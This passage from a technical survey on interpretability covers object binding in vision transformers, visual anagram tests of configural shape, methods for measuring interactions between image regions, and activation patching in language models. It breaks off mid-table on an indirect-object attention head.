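*Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines whether trained heads distinguish between similar objects. For example, the test compares two patches on one zebra with two patches, the same distance and direction apart, on different zebras in the same image. Neither category nor distance can therefore distinguish the pairs. Across eight vision transformers, the similarity of the patches' vectors ranked a same-animal pair above a different-animal pair 55–63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best comparisons based on attention reached 62–81%.

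Patches on the same object tend to take information from the same region of the image. *Objects as Addresses* calls the average location of that region the patch's attention address. In a selected DINOv2 head, the addresses of different body parts scored 93.5% on the same measure for distinguishing one person from another. Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when one copy moved, its address moved too, while the other's barely changed.

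Position accounts for part of this. The head's average keys (the k vectors above) vary smoothly across the image, and each query q uses this variation to give more weight to one region. In most of the networks tested, editing that part of the query shifted attention towards another object. The weight on a patch therefore depends on the content and position of both that patch and the querying patch.

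In vision-language models, different attention heads may handle an object's position and its features. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) identifies one group of heads that computes a position label for the next object to describe, and another that retrieves that object's features. On pictures of four coloured objects in a grid, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the image patches of the object being described.

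### Visual anagrams

The experiments on "same" and "different" used simple shapes, and many of the networks had further training on the task. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how existing classifiers recognise whole animals. Each visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

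A diffusion model generated the pictures. This kind of model turns noise into an image by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing some of it. At each step, the model made one noise estimate for the current arrangement with a prompt for a wolf, and another for the shuffled arrangement with a prompt for an elephant. The procedure put the second estimate back into the original order and added it to the first, so the shared image gradually came to satisfy both prompts. Both prompts asked for a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background.

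There are nine possible animals. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\Big]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair i, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct animals, and the bracket is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that looks only at which pieces are present must give both pictures the same answer, so it scores 0.

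Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The scores varied from near chance to close to human performance, as these examples show.

| Network | Main training signal | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 77.8% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7% |
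| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Category labels | 5.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain the differences in CSS. SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels have similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP's CSS is more than three times as high.

The older measure of shape-versus-texture bias is how often a network chooses the shape in pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network can raise its score by becoming worse at recognising texture. For instance, training on images with altered textures greatly increased the shape bias but hardly changed the CSS. Across all the networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64.

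A low CSS has more than one possible cause. The pictures are paintings, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs may fail because of their style. The networks also classified the pictures differently. SigLIP matched them to written category names, while others used classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

In ResNet-50, the internal representations of two pictures made from the same pieces stayed more similar than those of two different pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, but by the late layers the pictures of the same animal were more similar and sharing pieces made no difference. Across the networks, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between CSS and the influence of the animal category on the last layer.

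Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a model might be able to identify the animal from these edges alone. BagNets, which classify by adding up evidence from small patches, were used to test for this other shortcut. Their patches can cross the borders between pieces, yet all three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%.

### Long-range attention

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block of DINOv2 at a time to find where the network combines distant pieces. They let each patch attend either only to patches at most one or two steps away on the grid, or only to patches further away. The class token, which collects information for the final answer, could always attend everywhere.

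Keeping only nearby attention lowered the CSS sharply, especially when applied in the middle layers, while keeping only distant attention had little or no effect. Removing distant attention disrupted the low-scoring ViT-B/16 less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers combine pieces through long-range interactions.

The two restrictions remove very different amounts of attention, though, which may explain part of the gap. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and only 13 of them lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. Keeping only nearby attention therefore removes about 95% of the patches, while keeping only distant attention removes about 5%. The comparison with ViT-B/16 is more informative, because the same kind of restriction did less damage to that model.

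Each single-block test also leaves the other blocks intact, so it can show that one block works without nearby attention, but not that the whole network could work without it.

Doshi and colleagues infer from the attention and similarity results that networks with high scores represent an image as "more than the sum of its parts". The CSS doesn't establish that these representations are non-additive in the sense used here. If piece P to the left of piece Q makes a wolf and the reverse order makes an elephant, an additive classifier could give "wolf" one point for P on the left and one for Q on the right, and give "elephant" the opposite points. It would score 100% without any interaction between the pieces.

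Real classifiers recognise animals in many positions, so such a fixed template is unlikely to explain their success. Measuring the interaction would still require showing pieces alone in their positions and then together. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and doesn't directly examine how an object is composed of parts. The pieces are squares from a grid, so they need not correspond to parts such as an ear or a leg.

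### The comparison with human vision

The highest CSS values contrast sharply with earlier findings. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* had concluded that these networks encode local edges and some relations between them, but not how these fit together as a whole. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested this with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, which disrupted the overall shape but preserved most local features.

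The disruption made the animals harder for people to recognise, but not for the convolutional networks. Changes to training and architecture intended to make the networks more brain-like did not help, and none of the networks accurately predicted human judgements trial by trial. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports Elder's suggestion that networks would need training on a wider range of object tasks than naming categories.

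The anagram results fit that suggestion. SigLIP learned from images paired with text and DINOv2 from images alone, and both did far better than comparable transformers trained on category labels. But these networks also learned from different sets of images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training task. The newer results still show that deep networks can be sensitive to configuration.

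They don't overturn Baker and Elder's result for the networks tested in 2022, since ResNet-50 still scores poorly on anagrams. The two tests also measure different things. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette may change little. In the anagram test, people saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random grey pixels, then chose from nine icons. The best networks approached people's overall score, but a network can name both animals in an anagram without making the same mistakes as people, so a similar score doesn't show that networks recognise the animals in the same way.

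### Configural classifiers and single detectors

A network can also have a high CSS when several units together detect a configuration, rather than a single non-additive unit. In the formula for "same", 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a), one ReLU responds to a without b, and the other to b without a. Neither responds when the objects match, and "same" appears only when a later layer subtracts both from 1. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a wolf by adding up the outputs of many units that each respond to a different combination of a few pieces.

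Conversely, a non-additive unit can be insensitive to the arrangement of parts. The earlier AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1.5), is non-additive, but if a signals windows anywhere in the image and b signals wheels anywhere, its response is the same whether the wheels are below or above the windows.

Showing that one detector responds non-additively to a particular arrangement requires its responses to all seven images in the car table. The strongest evidence so far for a single relational feature is for the "same" direction at layer 5 of the transformers that Lepori and colleagues studied, because adding a direction there changed the network's judgement. The patches of two objects share this direction, so a search through individual units could easily miss it.

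## Measuring interactions between regions of an image

The four-image test only works if a researcher knows which two parts to compare, so in an ordinary photograph they first have to find the regions that interact. Attribution maps are the most common tool for finding important regions, but they give each region a single score, which mixes the region's own effect with its share of every interaction it takes part in.

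### One score per region hides the interaction

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), which can stand for an image with two regions that matter only together. They apply Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

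$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs equal α at each step. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, which integrates to ½, and the same holds for $x_2$. The scores are therefore (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes and its gradient is always 1, so the scores are (0, 1).

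Both answers are valid. The first divides the credit for a change in both regions, and the second gives the credit for adding region 2 when region 1 is already there. But neither pair of scores shows that the regions interact. From the baseline (0, 0), the additive function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ also gets (½, ½), and so does $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which acts as an OR. The interaction is 1 in the original function, 0 in the additive one and −1 in the OR.

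### A separate score for the combination

The Harsanyi dividend extends the four-image interaction formula to any set of regions, so each set gets its own score. Let v(S) be the response when the regions in S are visible and the baseline fills the rest. The dividend of a set T is

$$d(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

The table gives the dividends for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1).

| Baseline | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | d(1) | d(2) | d(1, 2) |
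|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction disappears with the second baseline because region 1 looks the same in the baseline as in the image, so hiding it changes nothing. A dividend therefore depends on both the image and the baseline.

The Shapley value, another common attribution score, divides each dividend equally among the regions in its set. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, write it as

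$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

From the baseline (0, 0), each region gets half of the pair's dividend of 1, so the Shapley values are also (½, ½).

The Shapley interaction index keeps the pair's score separate. With N for the set of all n regions, the index for regions i and j is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\Big]$$

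This is a weighted average of the pair's interaction over every choice of which other regions are visible. The product example has no other regions, so the index equals the dividend, which is 1 with the first baseline and 0 with the second.

Averaging over backgrounds can detect interactions that measuring against a single background can miss. In the earlier unit ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5), each pair has an interaction of 0.5 when the third part is present and 0 when it is absent. The Shapley interaction index weights these two backgrounds equally, so it is 0.25 for each pair. But averaging can also cancel interactions out. If two regions have an interaction of +1 when a third is absent and −1 when it is present, their index is 0.

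### The number of combinations

A vision transformer that cuts a 224×224 image into 16×16-pixel patches has 196 patches, which form 19,110 pairs and $2^{196}$ (about $10^{59}$) subsets. Measuring the dividend of every pair takes 19,307 images. This is feasible for one photograph, but the baseline covers about 99% of the area in each of those images. An exact Shapley interaction index would need all $2^{196}$ subsets.

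Heidari and colleagues avoid this by replacing the model with a tensor network surrogate, from which they can calculate the index exactly. This takes 4(n − 1) evaluations of the surrogate for one pair among n features, or 780 for 196 patches. The result can differ from the original model's index by up to 4ε, where ε is the surrogate's largest error on any subset. They tested the method on tabular and synthetic data. An image classifier would need a surrogate that is accurate for all combinations of visible patches.

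Another option is to use fewer, larger regions. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with 64 regions and merge them into a few coarse groups. Their method, CoPAIR, scores each group alone, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and tests every pair of them. They assume that interactions between three or more groups are small at this stage. If two groups matter only together, as in $x_1x_2$, CoPAIR may discard both before testing them as a pair.

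Their second method, TRACE, samples whole sets of regions. It keeps the sets that produce the highest score and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. TRACE can find two regions that have an effect only together, but it returns only the set, so the user can't tell whether the regions interact or their effects just add.

MoXI (2024) builds its set one patch at a time. According to *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), the version tested there always adds the patch that raises the model's output most, given the patches already visible. A redundant patch adds little once its counterpart is visible, so MoXI tends to add it later. But when two patches matter only together, neither raises the output on its own, so the procedure doesn't favor adding either one first.

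### Detecting interactions with second derivatives

Derivatives offer a way to search for interactions without masking anything. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ measures how fast the effect of $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ changes. It is zero everywhere if the two inputs don't interact. For a smooth function, the interaction between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is exactly the sum of this derivative over the square between them:

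$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2$$

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. In a network whose only non-linearity is the ReLU, it is zero almost everywhere, because the network is affine as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1.5) has an interaction of 0.5, but its second derivatives are zero except on the line a + b = 1.5, where they don't exist.

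Researchers therefore replace the ReLU with a smooth curve before computing the Hessian, often softplus, $\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. For the AND unit with both parts present, the mixed derivative is 0.235 when β = 1, 0.066 when β = 10, and practically zero when β = 100. A closer approximation to the original unit therefore makes the interaction harder to detect from this image.

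A Hessian also describes only small changes around one image, so it mainly detects interactions that pass through units near their thresholds. A unit that is far above its threshold when both parts are present may still depend on their combination, but the Hessian at that image won't show this.

### How H-Sets finds and scores a set of pixels

H-Sets uses the Hessian to find groups of pixels that interact, then gives each group a score. Mehrotra and colleagues designed it for convolutional image classifiers, and it explains the logit of one class.

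The method first divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network. Within a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score. It smooths the ReLUs and calculates the second derivatives between this pixel and all the others. It then forms a set from the starting pixel and the pixels whose second derivative with it is above 0.5.

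If the set is still too small, the method repeats the search from the pixels it has just added, up to 2,000 values on ImageNet. It then repeats the process in other regions until it has five sets. Mehrotra and colleagues say the segmentation favors merging pixels within a region, but their pseudocode uses the regions only to choose starting pixels.

They justify building large sets from pairs by noting that a group can interact only if every pair within it does. The converse is false, and a search can also group variables that don't interact. In $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$, a search that starts at $x_1$ puts all three variables in one set, even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ don't interact. The rule also concerns a function's behaviour over all inputs, while the Hessian is computed at only one. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the second derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_3$, so the pair looks additive in any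 image where $x_3$ is 0.

To score a set, H-Sets takes a subset T of its pixels and moves from the baseline to the image, as in Integrated Gradients. At each step, it measures how steeply the logit changes in the direction of those pixels:

$$g(T) = \int_0^1 \left|\nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot \hat{a}_T\right| d\alpha$$

Here $\hat{a}_T$ is a unit vector that points from the baseline towards the image for the pixels in T and is zero elsewhere. The set's score is the sum of g(T) over a random sample of its subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues call this sum an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but the formula for the dividend alternates between adding and subtracting terms, and this sum only adds them.

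### Redundancy and suppression in set scores

H-Sets is supposed to satisfy several axioms. One requires every score to be non-negative. Another, superadditivity, requires the union of two separate sets to score at least as much as the sum of their individual scores.

A network's responses often break the second rule, superadditivity. If two redundant regions each give a response of 1 alone and also give 1 together, the rule requires at least 2. If one region gives 1 and a second cancels it, the joint response is 0, but the rule requires at least 1. H-Sets' scores can obey the rule in these cases because a larger set has more subsets and none of the summed terms is negative. When the sum covers all subsets, enlarging a set cannot lower its score, whatever the network computes.

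The table applies H-Sets to four simple functions, with all subsets included, the image at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). It also shows Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?* Archipelago's score for a set S is v(S) − v(none), the change in the response when only that set is visible.

| Function | Effect of region 2 | Second derivative and dividend | Archipelago | H-Sets |
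|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Needed along with region 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.71 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | Adds to region 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.71 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | Redundant with region 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.71 |
| $x_1-x_1x_2$ | Suppresses region 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.35 |

H-Sets gives the same score to a conjunction, a sum and a redundant pair. Its score for suppression is also positive, even though the regions together leave the response unchanged. Archipelago's score falls to 0 for suppression, but it can't distinguish the first three functions either.

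H-Sets can therefore detect an interaction only in its first stage, where it keeps only second derivatives above +0.5. The conjunction passes this threshold, but redundancy and suppression fail because their second derivatives are negative. A suppressing pixel can still enter a set through another pixel. In ReLU(a − b − c), for example, the suppressors b and c have a positive second derivative with each other. Their score would still be positive, so the resulting map would not mark them as suppressors. Using the absolute value of the second derivative for detection and a true dividend for scoring would fix both problems, but would require more computation.

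The absolute value in g(T) also conflicts with two other axioms on the list. Linearity requires the scores for f and −f to cancel, but H-Sets gives both functions the same positive score. The set scores should add up to at most the total change in the response, but the conjunction scores 1.71 when the response changes by 1.

### Faithfulness and sparsity results

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels step by step with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and records how far the output for the predicted class falls. A larger average fall gives a higher faithfulness score. These are the ImageNet results.

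| Network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

H-Sets beat the other interaction methods on all four networks. But DeepLIFT, which scores each pixel separately by comparing activations with those for a reference image, beat H-Sets on two of them. On CUB, H-Sets scored between 0.60 and 0.65, the highest score on every network. Integrated Gradients was close behind at 0.56 to 0.61, beating MoXI on three of the four networks and Archipelago on all four.

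ROAD can show that a map highlights important pixels, but not that those pixels interact. The comparison also included CAFO and CASO, which search for a small change to the image that strongly affects the loss. They differ mainly in that CASO's approximation includes the Hessian, but their ROAD scores were identical to two decimal places for every network on both datasets.

Changing H-Sets' Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 also had little effect. For MobileNet on ImageNet, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 without a clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the strength of the interactions contributes little to the result. Choosing the starting pixels at random, instead of by Integrated Gradients, lowered the score on all four ImageNet networks, for example from 0.26 to 0.17 on ResNet. Some of H-Sets' advantage therefore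 comes from Integrated Gradients, an ordinary attribution method.

Sparsity measures how concentrated a map is, using the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and near 1 when a few pixels have almost all of the total. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for Archipelago, 0.72 to 0.96 for MoXI and 0.60 to 0.81 for Integrated Gradients. The cap on set size accounts for most of H-Sets' result. Five sets of 2,000 values cover at most 6.6% of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, which gives a Gini index of about 0.93 even if every value in the sets has the same score.

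The method is also slow. Its average time on ImageNet ranged from 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with 8 to 14 for Archipelago, 10 to 21 for MoXI and less than half a second for Integrated Gradients.

### Interactions that leak into individual scores

Some methods measure interactions by applying an attribution method to its own output. Integrated Hessians, for example, applies Integrated Gradients to the function and then to each of the resulting scores. This produces a score for every pair of regions and an individual score for each region.

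On $x_1x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0), the first step gives each region $x_1x_2/2$. The second step splits each of these equally between the regions, producing four scores of ¼. Two of these scores represent the interaction and total ½, and the other two appear as individual effects. Neither region has any effect alone, so half of the interaction has been wrongly counted as individual effects.

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) calculate how much of the interaction leaks into a region's individual score for the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. At (1, 1), region 2 has no effect alone, yet Integrated Hessians gives it an individual score of 4/9, and applying the Shapley value twice gives it 1/4. They explain that the second step also varies the region whose score it is explaining, which mixes the region's own effect with its interactions.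 A 2021 survey, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, lists Integrated Hessians as satisfying five of six desirable axioms, so those five don't prevent leakage.

Baniecki and colleagues instead keep region i visible and measure how its score changes as other regions appear. Region i's individual effect is its score when no other region is visible. They use the Shapley value to divide the rest of i's original score among the other regions, and they prove that the individual effect and these shares always add up to the original score.

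For $x_1x_2$ with ordinary Shapley values, each region scores 0 alone, so its individual effect is 0. Adding the other region raises its score to ½, so the two influences add up to the full interaction of 1. More generally, they prove that with Shapley values the individual effect equals the region's dividend. The two influences within a pair add up to the Shapley–Taylor index, a variant of the interaction index that divides the dividend of each larger group equally among the pairs in that group.

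The decomposition avoids leakage, but it preserves the original method's errors in the size of the scores. For example, gradient times input gives each region in $x_1x_2$ a score of 1 at (1, 1). The decomposition then reports an influence of 1 in each direction, for a total of 2, when the interaction is 1.

In tests with the vision-language model CLIP, the method found interactions between words and image patches. Baniecki and colleagues placed four photographs in a grid and measured how much of the explanation linked each object's name to the right photograph. When the text named all four objects, the standard attribution method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, the same as chance, and its extended version scored 0.84. This shows that the extension can match words with regions, but it doesn't measure interactions between two regions of the image.

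### Interactions that come from the mask

The measured interaction can depend on what replaces a hidden region, as with the AND unit and the grey patch. A photograph with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training set, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network combines parts of a real image. Sarpong and Commey consider the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) then never occur, but measuring the interaction from (0, 0) requires both.

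The masks can also create an interaction where none exists. Suppose a detector adds 1 for each of two neighbouring square regions, and each visible side of a grey square mask lowers its response by 0.1. One mask has four visible sides. Two neighbouring masks have six in total, because they merge and the border between them disappears.

| Regions masked | Parts visible | Mask edges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
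| Neither | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |

The interaction is 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + (−0.6) = 0.2, even though the detector just adds its two parts. If the squares didn't touch, both masks together would have eight edges and the interaction would be zero. This error would make nearby regions seem to interact more than distant ones. Brendel and Bethge masked only every second square in every second row, so shared borders can't explain the interactions they found.

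One check is to place the same two masks side by side on a plain background, which has no parts to combine. In this example, the result is again 0.2, and subtracting it removes the false interaction. The check works only if the masks have the same effect on both backgrounds.

Another option is to fill the gaps with realistic content. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of v(S) that averages the network's response over all images that match the visible regions, weighted by likelihood. This avoids unrealistic images but changes what the interaction means. If wheels almost always appear below car windows, the likely images will contain wheels even when the wheel region is hidden. Hiding that region then has little effect, and its interaction with the windows can disappear, as it did with the baseline (1, 0).

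Mehrotra and colleagues chose ROAD partly because simpler masking tests create artificial images. But their scores for sets of pixels depend on a path from a baseline, and the images along that path can be just as unrealistic. Baniecki and colleagues got similar results with different masks in their CLIP experiments. This suggests that links between words and patches don't depend heavily on the mask, but it doesn't show how much masks affect interactions between neighbouring regions.

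### Class outputs and internal detectors

These methods have mostly explained a network's final output. In the comparison above, H-Sets, Archipelago and MoXI explained class predictions. Gu and colleagues studied class probabilities and the answers of multimodal language models. Baniecki and colleagues studied the outputs of language models and the similarity between images and text in CLIP. They also used their method on an image generator's internal attention to find where concepts appear in a picture, but they did not apply it to a single feature detector.

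As with Brendel and Bethge's masking test, results for class logits don't show how a detector combines its parts. Windows and wheels could have purely additive effects on the car unit 4c:447 and still interact in the score for "sports car".

The formulas work for any number the network computes, so f could be the car unit's pre-activation at one position in the image. This would also make the exact calculation much faster. If the parts are windows, wheels and car body, eight images are enough to calculate every dividend, provided the researcher already knows where the parts are and has a suitable replacement for each.

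## Measuring interactions between components inside a network

A circuit explanation describes units, heads and the connections between them, so the most direct way to test it is to change those components rather than hide parts of the image. The usual method, activation patching, is to run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, then repeat one run with a single component's activation replaced by its activation from the other. The component's score is the resulting change in the output.

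In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's activation with the saved activation from the same component. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences that call for a location, so patching components that deal only with the language or the type of fact has no effect. For a vision network, the two inputs could be a photograph of a car and the same photograph with the car painted out.

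### Noising and denoising

The input that produces the behaviour of interest is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Noising inserts a component's corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts its clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component that computes either the AND or the OR of two inputs, A and B. In an AND, restoring A in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run switches the output off. In an OR, restoring A is enough to switch the output on, but corrupting A does nothing because B is still clean.

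The table shows this for the gates built earlier from ReLUs, where 1 means a clean input and 0 means a corrupted one. Each effect is the response with A clean minus the response with A corrupted.

| Gate | Denoising A | Noising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum, a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows each gate's interaction. Noising measures the effect of A when B is present, and denoising measures it when B is absent, so they give the same result only if A and B combine additively.

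OR-type redundancy occurs in language models. When researchers remove certain attention heads, backup heads partly compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so noising the original component would show only about 30% of its effect.

A high denoising score can also be misleading for a late component. In an invented example from the same guide, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time detects only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything computed before it.

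### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuit searches

Researchers often use patching to search for a whole circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses which connections these searches recover. It sorts connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates (whose inputs contribute additively). It shows that noising and denoising both recover all the inputs of ADDER gates, but only noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates, and only denoising recovers all the inputs of OR gates.

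The result for the remaining gates depends on the search method. A greedy search with noising removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. If it tests input A of an OR gate first, it finds no change and removes A. Removing B would then switch the output off, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. A faster method, which estimates every connection's effect from gradients while all the others are intact, found neither input of the OR.

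A circuit that includes only one input of an OR can still reproduce the network's output, so it passes the usual test of faithfulness. But it is incomplete, because the other input can still produce the behaviour when the circuit is removed from the network.

### The interaction term in a patching score

The gates have only two inputs, but the same relation holds for a component in a full transformer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by treating everything that reaches the output without passing through the component as the second input, which they call the bypass. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers past it.

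Let Y(x, m) be the output when the network runs on input x but the component has the activation it would have on input m. With c for clean and r for corrupted, the two patching effects are

$$\text{noising} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,r), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(r,c) - Y(r,r)$$

and their difference is

$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(r,c) - Y(c,r) + Y(r,r)$$

This is the four-image formula with four runs instead of images. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure effect, because the bypass stays at its corrupted value throughout. The noising effect is the pure effect plus the interaction. Noising is currently the default in research on transformers, so the usual patching score includes the whole interaction without showing how large it is.

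Measuring the interaction takes little compute. The runs Y(c,c) and Y(r,r) are the same for every component, so a network with n components needs 2n + 2 runs for each pair of inputs.

If the network after the component is smooth, the interaction can also be written as

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass. $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the network's output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs.

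Suppose the component adds m to a number, the bypass adds b, and the rest of the network squares the total. The corrupted input gives m = 0 and b = 0, and the clean input gives m = 1 and b = 2. The noising effect is 9 − 4 = 5 and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is 5 − 1 = 4. The Hessian form gives the same answer, because it multiplies the change in m (1), the change in b (2) and the second derivative of a square (2).

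The interaction is zero if the input change leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two are additive across the parallelogram, as they are whenever the rest of the network is affine there. The Hessian form doesn't apply to ReLU networks such as InceptionV1, but the four-run formula and the conditions for a zero interaction still hold.

The measured interaction depends on the choice of corrupted input. In the squaring example, halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter, whereas a linear effect would halve. A network can therefore look nearly additive only because the clean and corrupted inputs are very similar.

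### How large the interactions are in language models

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the two effects for every attention head in several language models and compared the resulting rankings of the heads. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
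| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are most alike, as the Hessian form suggests. The clearest example is the two versions of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, because they differ only in how the researchers corrupted the prompt.

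They also measured interactions in 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs. Researchers use such models to check circuit-finding methods because they already know the correct circuit. In 99 of the 129, every interaction was practically zero. The compiler stores each variable in its own perpendicular set of directions, so most operations never combine a patched variable with anything else that changed. A method that works well on these models may therefore fail on a trained network.

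The indirect object task shows how interactions distort the scores of individual heads. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The output is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name. Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task consisting of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

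| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 | +0.29 (12) |
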